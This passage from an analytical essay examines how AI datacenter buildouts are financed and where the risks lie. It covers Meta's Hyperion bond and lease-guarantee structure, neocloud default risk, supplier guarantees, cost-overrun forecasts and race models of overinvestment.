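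Some suppliers have also funded these customers' spending. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on renting that company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, but none of the money came from people using AI. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, count this circular financing among the reasons to doubt the valuations of some private AI developers. But they reject the idea that the whole industry is a bubble, because the largest suppliers have high profits and real sales.

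Circular financing is a smaller concern for Anthropic than it was a year ago. By its October filing, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also has large sales to outside customers, but it can't meet its present spending without new money from investors or lenders. In July it projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030. If that projection still holds, OpenAI would burn about $193 billion of the total from 2028 through 2030, so it would depend on outside money well after many of its campuses open.

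Carpinelli and colleagues expect that if AI capacity exceeds demand, independent developers will suffer most, while large companies with other income will absorb the shock. But a hyperscaler that loses a major tenant also loses part of its backlog, and any stake it holds in that tenant will fall in value at the same time. It could rent the empty racks to someone else, but it would have to compete on price with other owners who have spare capacity.

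## Meta's Hyperion campus and the debt behind AI datacenters

Meta is building Hyperion, a roughly 2-gigawatt campus in Louisiana, mostly with money borrowed by a separate legal entity. In October 2025 that entity sold about $27 billion of bonds, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes as the largest investment-grade corporate debt issue in American history. Debt is investment-grade when rating agencies think default is unlikely. Other borrowers have since copied the arrangement, so its terms are a good guide to who loses money if an AI campus loses its tenant.

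### How the deal works

Meta originally owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent of it for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl, a firm that specializes in private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). The bonds came from Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle (a legal entity that exists only to own one project and borrow against it). They pay 6.58 percent interest and mature in 2049. The project has $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, so its leverage is about 90 percent. Meta's own leverage was 25 percent at the end of 2025, based on the book value of its equity.

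Meta (2025) reported that the Blue Owl funds put about $7 billion of cash into the venture and that Meta received about $3 billion back. But some of the capital Blue Owl raised was itself debt, so its investors probably have closer to $2.5 billion at risk. Adding that to the bonds gives almost exactly $30 billion.

The money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips, so the bondholders' collateral is the part of the campus that lasts longest. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the capacity as 2.064 gigawatts. The $27 billion of development costs therefore comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt, the same as for Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. At his prices, Meta would spend about another $58 billion on computing equipment.

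Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under a four-year lease that it can renew four times. Leases to hyperscalers typically run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Investors whose last payment is due in 2049 would be unlikely to accept a tenant that could leave in 2033 at no cost, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed minimum, it pays the difference, subject to conditions. The minimum starts at about $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), and falls over time.

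Meta also bears most of the construction risk. According to a blog post by findvalue23 in *Study*, based on S&P's report, Meta covers any costs above 105 percent of the budget and pays full rent even if the buildings are late, in return for credits later. If Hyperion overran by 58 percent, the average for buildings in Flyvbjerg's data, the extra cost would be about $15.7 billion, of which the venture would pay about $1.4 billion and Meta the other $14.3 billion.

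### If Meta leaves in 2033

Suppose Meta doesn't renew its first lease and the campus sells for half its guaranteed value. The guarantee's value in 2033 and the bond's exact repayment schedule are not public, so the example relies on three assumptions:

- Beignet repays the bonds in 20 equal annual payments of about $2.5 billion from 2029, which leaves $24.2 billion owed in 2033.
- The guaranteed minimum has fallen to $25 billion by then. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation, cites the JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest as saying that the minimum always stays above the outstanding debt.
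- The conditions for the guarantee are met, and the bondholders get their money before the owners, who split what is left 80–20.

The buyer pays $12.5 billion and Meta pays the other $12.5 billion. The table shows how much each party loses, and how that changes if Meta can't pay.

| | Meta pays the guarantee | Meta can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guarantee payment | $12.5 billion | None |
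| Bondholders' loss | None | $11.7 billion, or 48% |
| Blue Owl's loss on its $2.5 billion | About $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Meta's loss | $12.5 billion and most of its 20% stake | All of its 20% stake |

Blue Owl would have received some rent by then. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion over the first four years, and bond payments would take about $10 billion of it. Blue Owl's share of the rest, before expenses, is about $1.9 billion, so after eight years it would roughly get its money back but make no profit. MTS also relays Cembalest's report that Meta promised Blue Owl a minimum return. If that is right, Meta would owe more.

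Meta would have little reason to leave in these circumstances. If the rent stayed the same, renewing for four years would cost about $12.3 billion, roughly as much as the guarantee payment, and Meta would still have a campus to use or sublet. Leaving would cost Meta little only if the campus were worth about as much as the guaranteed minimum, and in that case another tenant would be easy to find. In practice, the guarantee makes the four-year lease close to a 16-year commitment.

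The bondholders depend heavily on Meta's ability to pay, which looks safe for one campus, since $12.5 billion is about five weeks of Meta's expected capital spending in 2026. But Meta has begun to repeat the arrangement. In July, Meta (2026) announced a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock as the 80 percent owner. The project has $12.5 billion of debt against $14 billion of development costs, the same pattern of four-year leases, and a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion. A fall in demand for AI could make Meta want to leave both sites just as both lost value.

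Ownership of the bonds is also concentrated. MTS reports that the asset manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them, and Fortune (2025) puts BlackRock's purchase at more than $3 billion.

### Why companies pay extra to borrow this way

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the arrangement's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid by borrowing directly, and that this adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the bonds. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent.

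He thinks the main benefit is to Meta's share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and might value it less highly if its accounts showed tens of billions of dollars more in buildings and debt. The short leases also give Meta flexibility, which Bisnow reports its leaders want because they don't know how much capacity they will need for training AI models in the long run. The guarantee removes much of that flexibility when demand is weak, but Meta could still leave cheaply if, for example, the campus no longer suited its chips and another company wanted it.

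The accounting follows from the short leases. A lease becomes a liability on the balance sheet when it begins, and Hyperion's begin in 2029. Meta hasn't recorded a liability for the guarantee because it doesn't consider a payment probable. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this regulatory arbitrage, and he is right that the balance sheet understates what Meta has promised. But his claim that one of the two obligations is certain to come due is slightly too strong, since Meta would owe nothing if it left when the campus was worth more than the minimum. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially difficult to audit.

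The sums across the industry are much larger. Moody's, another rating agency, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. The total has probably risen a good deal since then. BTW Media reports that Meta's commitments on leases that had not yet begun grew from $183 billion at the end of March to $279 billion at the end of June, and that Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July. The commitments cover up to 30 years of rent, so they shouldn't be added to ordinary debt dollar for dollar.

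Companies disclose the leases and guarantees in the notes to their accounts, and the rating agencies count at least some of them, so "hidden" is too strong a word for most of this. But someone who looks only at reported debt will miss them. Outsiders also struggle to tell which fund or insurer would bear a loss, because the special-purpose vehicles sell their bonds privately and few people can read the full terms.

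### Companies with cash and companies without it

The hyperscalers began the buildout with enormous profits, but their spending now exceeds those profits. S&P expects Meta's free operating cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to be minus $22 billion in 2026, minus $71 billion in 2027 and minus $39 billion in 2028, a total shortfall of $132 billion (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending*). Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for a second consecutive quarter, and its shares then had their worst day on record. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, according to the Chinese financial news report *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (Yicai, 2026). Amazon plans to borrow up to $80 billion against its hardware.

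These companies could close the gap by building less, because advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services would still bring in cash. Neoclouds, the smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, can't do that as easily, because they would still have to service the debt on what they have already bought.

CoreWeave has $72 billion of liabilities and operates 51 datacenters, according to New York Times figures cited in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that collects October reporting from several newspapers. CoreWeave typically leases its buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter periods. If the price of computing power had fallen when its customers' contracts ended, it would earn less while still owing the same for its buildings. Some investors compare it to WeWork, the office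 company that failed with a similar mismatch. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers include Meta and Microsoft, which are far more likely to pay than WeWork's small tenants were.

Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's campus in Ohio, has not completed any datacenters. It needs $174 billion of capital to deliver on $430 billion of contracted revenue, most of it from OpenAI, and its stock market listing is on hold. Another neocloud, Nebius, needs roughly $250 billion for 5 gigawatts and has raised perhaps 20 percent of it, according to its chief executive. A few bad months in the credit market can stop construction at companies like these, even if demand for AI stays strong.

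### The tightening of autumn 2026

Lenders became more selective in the autumn. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, published on September 22, 2026, describes buyers of highly rated bonds as cautious about AI-related companies but keen to buy the debt of banks and industrial firms. Global issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh.

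Part of the trouble was the quantity of debt. AI-linked companies had issued 49 percent of new investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026). Fund managers usually limit how much they lend to one industry, so even a financially sound borrower may have to offer a higher rate when they already own similar bonds. The drop in issuance probably also overstates how much lenders' willingness to lend changed, because June was unusually busy and companies that had just borrowed had less need to borrow again.

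Investors judged weaker borrowers more harshly. In mid-October CoreWeave's shares fell almost 25 percent in a week, and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent, according to the Financial Times and Axios. The New York Times reported that bond prices implied a better than 60 percent chance that the company would fail to meet its obligations.

The yield can be converted into a rough probability of default. If safe government bonds yield 5 percent and lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the extra 10 points of yield compensate for a 17 percent chance of default each year, or about 60 percent over five years. Investors also want a reward for taking the risk, so the true probability is usually lower than the implied one. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market moves irrational, and the shares rebounded after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen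 Huang, defended the company. The yield is a reasonable guide to what new unsecured borrowing would have cost CoreWeave that week, but it doesn't raise the cost of the company's existing fixed-rate debt.

On October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It expects Meta's debt, including leases, to rise from about 0.1 times annual earnings in 2025 to above the limit for its current AA- rating, 1.0 times, as early as 2027. Estrada reports that much of the increase comes from leasing datacenters, so S&P's calculation includes them even though Meta moved them off its balance sheet. S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its rivals, which can rent computing power to other companies, while Meta depends mainly on better advertising and new apps. Meta replied that its AI investments were already producing better returns for advertisers.

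S&P's negative outlook on Meta is a mild warning that it may downgrade the company within two years. Meta would remain well within investment grade even after a one-notch cut, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). The outlook matters to Hyperion's bondholders because their bonds' A+ rating depends on Meta's credit.

Credit was still available to strong companies. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) judged in early November that the funding could slow but was unlikely to stop. Yicai reports that the extra yield on investment-grade bonds over government debt was still close to its lowest since 2000, and that Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast for hyperscaler borrowing. The tightening so far therefore mostly affects neoclouds and developers. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, whom Estrada cites, argues that limits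 on capital and power could make the boom last longer. This is plausible because the companies that get funding will face fewer competitors. The fiber carriers faced no such restraint until they had laid most of their cables.

### Guarantees from chip suppliers

Chip companies have started to use their own credit to support customers that can't borrow cheaply. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through early 2032, datacenter capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. Yicai reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed the residual value of several datacenter projects and is backing the lease on the Ohio campus. Alphabet supports some of the lease payments of Fluidstack, a start-up that rents computing capacity for large AI customers.

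Epoch AI describes a deal to finance hardware for Anthropic, in which a special-purpose vehicle sold $34.5 billion of notes. About $30 billion of these are senior notes with a guarantee from the chip designer Broadcom. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the senior investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted before any repayment and the racks sold for $10 billion, the senior investors would get that $10 billion and another $20 billion from Broadcom, while the junior investors would lose their entire $4.5 billion. The junior notes pay 8.5 percent, compared with 5.75 percent on one class of senior notes.

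Guarantees like these shift risk from lenders to suppliers. They are likely to come due when customers want fewer chips, which is also when a supplier's sales fall. A large, profitable supplier can survive that for a few projects, but Chicago Booth finds that this part of the market can't be measured reliably, so it is hard to know how many guarantees exist.

### Could the losses spread?

In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Their bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), estimates that private credit funds had lent a little over $200 billion to AI-related companies. That was almost 8 percent of all their loans, though the average fund had only about 5 percent of its loans in such companies. These funds mostly lock in their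 investors' money for years, so they are less exposed to runs than banks are. AI investment in the United States was about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s, whereas Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large.

The same economists found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Lenders were treating AI companies as ordinary borrowers, which the economists saw as inconsistent with shareholders valuing them as if they would earn extraordinary profits. Either the lenders had underestimated the risk or the shareholders had overestimated the profits.

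Their reassurance about the boom's size is already out of date. They expected American datacenter spending to reach between 0.8 and 1.3 percent of GDP within five years, while Van Nieuwerburgh now projects an average of 3.63 percent through 2032. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. A judgment that the risks are moderate because the boom is small would need to be reassessed with the 2026 figures.

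Others worry more about the connections between AI companies than about size. In an interview quoted by Yicai, Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, said AI companies have invested so heavily in one another that trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest. Microsoft, for example, owns 27 percent of OpenAI and is its largest cloud supplier, so if OpenAI cut its orders, Microsoft would lose both cloud revenue and some of the value of its stake. Adrian also pointed to investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares and might have to sell when prices drop.

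Banks are also exposed, though less directly, through their lending to private credit funds. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, estimates these credit lines at about $220 billion, with commercial estimates as high as $500 billion. The roughly $200 billion lent to AI companies is about a seventh of the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Shaping Tomorrow also cites a European Central Bank comparison of that subprime total with all American private credit, about $1.4 trillion, which is misleading for AI because most private credit goes to other industries.

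Datacenter shares already behave less like steady, rent-paying property. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the beta of American datacenter property companies rose from about 0.5 to about 1, so when the stock market falls 10 percent, their shares now tend to fall about 10 percent instead of 5. He still considers it premature to call the buildout a systemic risk of the kind that past credit booms created.

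A downturn would therefore most likely cause heavy losses at neoclouds, developers and the funds that lend to them, followed by slower economic growth. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth fell by more than one percentage point on average in the year after earlier investment booms ended. A banking crisis would probably require larger losses than today's known loans could produce, or a large amount of borrowing that regulators haven't yet found.

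### Spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters expect spending to grow strongly in 2027 and then slow sharply. The S&P figure in the table comes from Yicai, and the others from Huanqiu's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”*, a Chinese news report of November 27, 2026.

| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI capital spending | Almost doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Close to flat from early in the year |
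| S&P | Six large cloud companies | $1.3 trillion | Not given |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | Not given |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | Up about 25% | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | Not given | Growth slows to 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | Not given | Falls about 10% |

The disagreement about 2027 amounts to about $200 billion of spending, the difference between 25 and 50 percent growth on the roughly $800 billion that Goldman's forecast implies for 2026. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capital spending, which is a reason for some caution about the predicted slowdown.

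Credit conditions in 2027 will affect AI datacenter construction. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds that year, up from $368 billion in 2026, and much of that money is for projects in 2028. If lenders refuse, construction will slow even if the companies want to keep building. JPMorgan also thinks the bond market is close to its limit, and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow.

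A plateau would help some companies and hurt others. S&P expects Meta's cash shortfall to shrink in 2028 because its spending, though still rising to $252 billion, will grow more slowly. Chipmakers' sales would stop growing, and a neocloud that had counted on new investors to refinance its old debts might not find them. Capital Economics estimates that the 10 percent fall it expects would take only 0.1 percentage points off American economic growth but would have a larger effect on the Asian economies that make the equipment.

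Datacenter spending would remain very high even if it stopped growing after 2027. JPMorgan forecasts 151 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 through 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027. Each year would add about 30 gigawatts. At the earlier break-even figure of $9.4 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, owners would need to increase their annual revenue by roughly $280 billion every year to earn their required return.

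## What the cases have in common, and what they predict for AI investment

The table compares the satellite, fiber and fusion cases with the AI campuses now under construction.

| | Iridium | Starlink | US fiber carriers | ITER and NIF | AI campuses, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What missed the plan | Demand, by 91% or more | Demand, by over 75% | Prices, which fell 65% a year | Cost, time and, at NIF, performance | Time at some sites, cost unclear |
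| Capacity committed before demand was known | Nearly all | Under a quarter of the planned satellites | Trenches and cable, but not all the equipment | All of it, with no customers expected | Many gigawatts under contract, mostly unbuilt |
| Source of funds | Shares, loans and bonds | SpaceX's other income and private share sales | Shares, loans and bonds | Governments | Hyperscalers' profits and, increasingly, debt |
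| Life of the main asset | Over 10 years | Years, not decades | Decades for the trench | Decades | 3 to 7 years for chips, about 20 for buildings |
| Fate of investors | Lost over 99% | Still own a growing business | Most carriers went bankrupt | Governments kept paying | Unknown |
| Later use | A new owner kept it running | In use | Partial, with much fiber probably never lit | NIF reached ignition ten years late, ITER is unfinished | Likely for buildings and power, doubtful for old chips |

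Construction cost was not the main problem in any of the commercial cases. How far a project missed its targets also doesn't explain whether it survived. Starlink and NIF both missed badly, but their owners could keep paying, whereas Iridium's lenders lost patience within a year.

Investment can also collapse while use keeps growing. Capital spending by publicly traded American telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Internet traffic kept growing throughout. Even if forecasts that people will use much more AI in 2030 are right, datacenter construction could still fall steeply before then.

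These cases suggest what can go wrong but not how often it does, because they are few and most are famous for going badly. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* has the same weakness where it compares AI with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. All four began with a real technological breakthrough and ended in recession, so they can't show how often such booms end well. Estimating probabilities requires a larger sample, such as Flyvbjerg's.

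### A forecast for a gigawatt campus

Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus can serve as the planner's estimate for a reference class forecast. The simplest approach puts each part of it in its own reference class. Buildings went 62 percent over budget on average in Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, and electricity transmission went 8 percent over. If the computing equipment arrives at its contract price, the forecast in billions of dollars is:

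(11 × 1.62) + (2 × 1.08) + 28 = 48

That is 17 percent over budget. Using the newer average of 58 percent for buildings lowers the total by less than half a billion dollars. The choice of class matters far more:

| Reference class | Correction | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median IT project | None, or slightly negative | $41 billion or less |
| Each part in its own class | 62% on buildings, 8% on power | $48 billion |
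| Average IT project, 2011 sample | 27% on everything | $52 billion |
| Each part in its own class, with equipment 20% over | As above, plus 20% on equipment | $54 billion |
| Average building | 62% on everything | $66 billion |
| Average IT project, latest sample | 73% on everything | $71 billion |

An AI campus can be placed in the IT class because it is a computer system whose parts depend on one another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that custom design and hasty decisions cause the most extreme IT overruns, and AI companies are building in a hurry. A planner who treats the chips as ordinary deliveries may overlook the work of getting tens of thousands of them to run together.

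But the IT class gives both the lowest and the highest forecast in the table. Most IT projects don't go over budget, so correcting by the median adds nothing, while correcting by the average adds $30 billion, for a total of $71 billion. A campus that matched the worst 18 percent of IT projects, which averaged 453 percent over budget in Percival's summary, would cost $227 billion. A software project can overrun that much by paying programmers for years longer than planned, but it is hard to see how a campus could, since two-thirds of its budget buys finished equipment from manufacturers. If that equipment came in at its contract price, the buildings and power works would have to cost 3.3 times their budget for the campus to reach even $71 billion.

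Splitting the campus into parts is therefore the better method, though it has weaknesses. The buildings in Flyvbjerg's data include museums, concert halls and skyscrapers, many of them one-off designs, so 62 percent may be too high for rows of similar datacenter halls. The 8 percent for power is probably too low for a site that needs its own gas plant. But power is such a small part of the budget that doubling its cost would add only $2 billion.

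The equipment is a bigger uncertainty. A company that approves a campus now and orders the chips in two years has no contract price for them yet. If the equipment costs 20 percent more than expected, the total rises to $54 billion. The company may also switch to newer, more expensive chips, but that would change what the campus contains and add computing power.

Problems in one part can also spread to the others. This doesn't by itself change the average total cost, which is the sum of the parts' average costs whether or not the parts are linked. But it makes very bad outcomes more likely, since the buildings, power and equipment tend to go wrong together. A lender should therefore plan for more than $48 billion. Percival recommends budgets large enough to cover 80 to 95 percent of outcomes. Nobody has published the data to calculate such a budget for AI campuses, but if the buildings tripled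 in cost, the total would be about $63 billion, a reasonable figure for a stress test.

Even a typical overrun is manageable for the investor, and it would do far less damage than losing half the tenants. The extra $7 billion, spread over 20 years at a 10 percent cost of capital, raises the annual revenue that the campus needs by 9 percent, from $9.4 billion to about $10.2 billion.

The schedule forecast depends less on the choice of class. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that public-sector IT projects took 24 percent longer than planned on average, even though the typical one stayed within budget. The average schedule overrun was 45 percent for dams and 34 percent for Foresight's datacenters. On these figures, a campus planned for 24 months would take 30 to 35 months.

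An eight-month delay after the chips arrive would use up 13 percent of their five-year life, or about $3.7 billion of the $28 billion. Owners can avoid much of this loss by ordering chips later, if they recognize the delay in time. Early procurement delays are one warning sign, since Flyvbjerg's study of high-speed railways, which Friedemann quotes, linked them to the worst overruns. A late transformer order could delay an AI campus in much the same way.

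### Do the differences favor AI?

AI's defenders argue that repeating the same designs should reduce overruns and delays. Fast construction helps too, since Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year of a project's duration added 4.2 percentage points to its average cost risk. But repeating a design doesn't create demand. Iridium launched dozens of nearly identical satellites, and the fiber carriers laid the same kind of cable for thousands of miles, yet both had too few customers.

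The owners' wealth is a more important difference. Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers at $381 billion in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI and four neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) added about $38 billion, or 9 percent of the combined total. Companies with large existing businesses did most of the spending, whereas many of the fiber carriers were indebted newcomers. This makes a wave of bankruptcies among the biggest owners unlikely, but the campuses may still be unprofitable, and rich owners can keep overbuilding long after a poorer company would have run out of money.

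Building in steps should prevent some of that. *AI for AI* (2026) models an investor who adds power capacity for datacenters a little at a time. The investor's best policy is to build mainly when supply is short and demand is high, and to stop once the next addition is no longer worth its cost, even if the existing capacity is very valuable. One reason to stop is that new capacity takes revenue from old capacity.

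Building in stages can keep a company from overbuilding, but it doesn't stop competitors from adding too much capacity. Suppose one company owns a campus that earns $11 billion a year, and a second campus would reduce rents by 10 percent. Each campus would then earn $9.9 billion. If the first company built the second campus, its total revenue would rise by only $8.8 billion, less than the $9.4 billion it needs, so it would wait. A rival with no campus would collect the full $9.9 billion, so it would build.

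Shortages also weaken staging. BIS warns that when power and chips are scarce, companies may sign long contracts to secure future supply, which leaves them more exposed if demand disappoints. It also notes that the contractors who build datacenters have fairly weak balance sheets, so a cut in orders could bankrupt some of them. But shortages also limit how much capacity can open at once, which supports rents while they last.

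Current demand is strong, but a successful project has to beat its own forecast, not an outsider's. ENR's *Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, a trade magazine's account of Flyvbjerg and Bester's research, reports that benefits exceeded the forecast by enough to outweigh the cost overrun in about 20 percent of cases, though the samples are small for most types of project. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge had a benefit overrun of 90 percent, double its cost overrun. Such successes are uncommon but not extremely rare, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales so far make one more plausible for AI.

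Short-lived chips are the clearest disadvantage of AI buildouts. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in a paper skeptical of the AI boom that chips may become economically obsolete within two or three years. His estimate is at the pessimistic end of the range. High prices for short-term computing in the summer of 2026 suggest that old chips were still useful then. But even if chips last five years, their owners have little time to wait for customers.

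A short life also means a glut would clear sooner. Suppose chips last five years, their ages are evenly spread, demand is flat, and capacity is 50 percent above what customers want. If owners stopped buying chips, a fifth of the capacity would retire each year and the surplus would disappear in about 20 months. In a boom most chips are new, so the surplus would take longer to clear, though probably not the 7 to 14 years the fiber surplus might have needed. A faster recovery would help companies that build after the glut, but the owners of the surplus chips would still lose most of what they paid.

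The most serious problem for a forecaster is that the campuses share a market. Suppose each of ten campuses has a 20 percent chance of failing to find enough customers. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least five would be about 3 percent. If the campuses could only fail together, because of a single fall in demand, it would be 20 percent. Each project is a separate case in Flyvbjerg's data, so the data can make the whole buildout look safer than it is.

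### The race to build

In a race, companies may build too much even when everyone forecasts correctly. Suppose five companies compete for future profits worth $1,000 billion today, and each wins a share equal to its share of total investment. If n companies compete for a prize V, each does best, given what the others do, by investing:

V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

For five companies this is $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Each wins $200 billion and makes a profit of $40 billion. If all five halved their spending, they would split the same prize and make $120 billion each. But if only one company halved its spending, its share would fall to 11 percent and its profit to $31 billion, so none wants to cut first. If each spent the full $160 billion and the prize turned out to be worth only $500 billion, each would lose $60 billion.

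In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) builds a fuller model of this contest that includes debt and suppliers that invest in their own customers, and fits it to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much where demand responds less to lower prices. The lower estimate means that a third of the investment is excess, which would be about $250 billion of the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2026.

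The model also explains how a disappointment could become a bust. Companies that borrowed have to sell specialized hardware when few others want it, which pushes its price down further. Committing money early makes this more likely. BIS used the model to test a scenario in which AI's productivity falls by half and some of the financing unwinds, and found that the industry as a whole could lose money.

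These results depend on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the profits, and there is some evidence against it. Friedemann quotes Flyvbjerg on a study of 500 brands in which almost half of the pioneers failed, compared with 8 percent of the companies that entered later. Consumer brands are a distant comparison, but leading AI developers may also lose their advantage. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it priced and presented as a rival to the best American models. If customers can easily switch between such models, winning the race may be worth much less than the companies expect. They would still have overbuilt, because they base their investment on that expectation.

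Other models suggest that racing companies may not stop even when the odds turn against them. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) studies a winner-take-all race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), in which competition removes the value of waiting for more information. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes another model in which companies may keep racing after the expected value of winning has become negative, because any catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out. Both results are theoretical and don't measure how AI companies actually decide.

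*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models a cycle of boom and bust in which heavier investment makes both the boom and the bust larger. The cycle can repeat even while the market keeps growing. Better forecasting therefore has limited benefits when companies are racing each other. Correcting each company's estimate would make its budget more accurate, but the companies could still build too much in total.

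### Four predictions

The confidence levels in the table are judgments based on the evidence above, not model outputs. The neoclouds in the last row are CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda and Nebius.

| Subject | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cost | American gigawatt campuses approved in 2025 and 2026 will cost 5 to 35% more than their approved estimates on average, after inflation | 70% | An average outside that range for the first ten campuses with both figures |
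| Schedule | More than half of the gigawatt campuses due by the end of 2028 will reach full power at least three months late | 85% | Half or more opening on time or less than three months late, measured from the date given at approval |
| Sector-wide returns | American AI capacity that opens from 2026 through 2028 will earn less than 10% a year on average | 65% | Racks from those years renting for at least $1.7 million a year, averaged over five years, with nearly all in use |
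| Weaker firms | At least one of five neoclouds will default or restructure its debt by the end of 2029 | 75% | All five paying their lenders on the original terms |

The cost prediction could be wrong, because repeated designs could keep the average overrun below 5 percent or a sharp rise in chip prices could push it above 35 percent. The prediction may also be hard to check, because companies rarely publish both an approved estimate and a final cost for the same campus. The schedule prediction is more likely to be right, since both past projects and the AI campuses measured so far support it.

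The prediction about returns is the least certain. The race models and the record of past projects both suggest returns below 10 percent, but AI revenue has repeatedly exceeded outside forecasts. Wang and Chen also cite research on stock prices that found a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely without necessarily lowering average returns. The test uses rents because much of the capacity will serve its owners' products, where outsiders can't see the revenue. At a rent of $1.7 million per rack, a gigawatt campus that cost $48 billion would roughly break even at a 10 percent cost of capital. A hyperscaler could still do well at lower rents if cheap computing made its advertising or software more profitable.

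If each neocloud had a 30 percent chance of default and the defaults were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83 percent. The actual chance is lower because the neoclouds would tend to fail or survive together, and because Nvidia or another supplier might rescue one. The chance that any of the five largest hyperscalers defaults over the same period is very low, perhaps 3 percent, because most of them could cut their spending and rely on income from their other businesses.

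Independent AI developers are harder to classify. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, suggests that cheaper Chinese models will shift profits within the industry rather than drive out every company that sells access to its own models. The most exposed are developers with models close to the best but without the other businesses that protect large American companies. This is a hypothesis based on share prices, which reflect what investors expected in the days after a release.

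## Financial pressure to deploy AI models quickly

If AI capacity earns less than its owners need, the developers that rent it will have a stronger reason to release new models early. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing over 12 months, or roughly $190 million a day, whether or not it has a new model to sell. The owners of the chips also lose money as their equipment ages. If the $28 billion of equipment in a gigawatt campus lasts five years, it loses about $470 million in value each month.

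Developers also need growth because they raise money on forecasts of much higher sales. OpenAI has told investors to expect its revenue to triple in 2027. A late model could make them doubt that forecast while the company is still raising money from them. Competition adds to the pressure because many of Anthropic's customers can switch to a competitor's better model at short notice.

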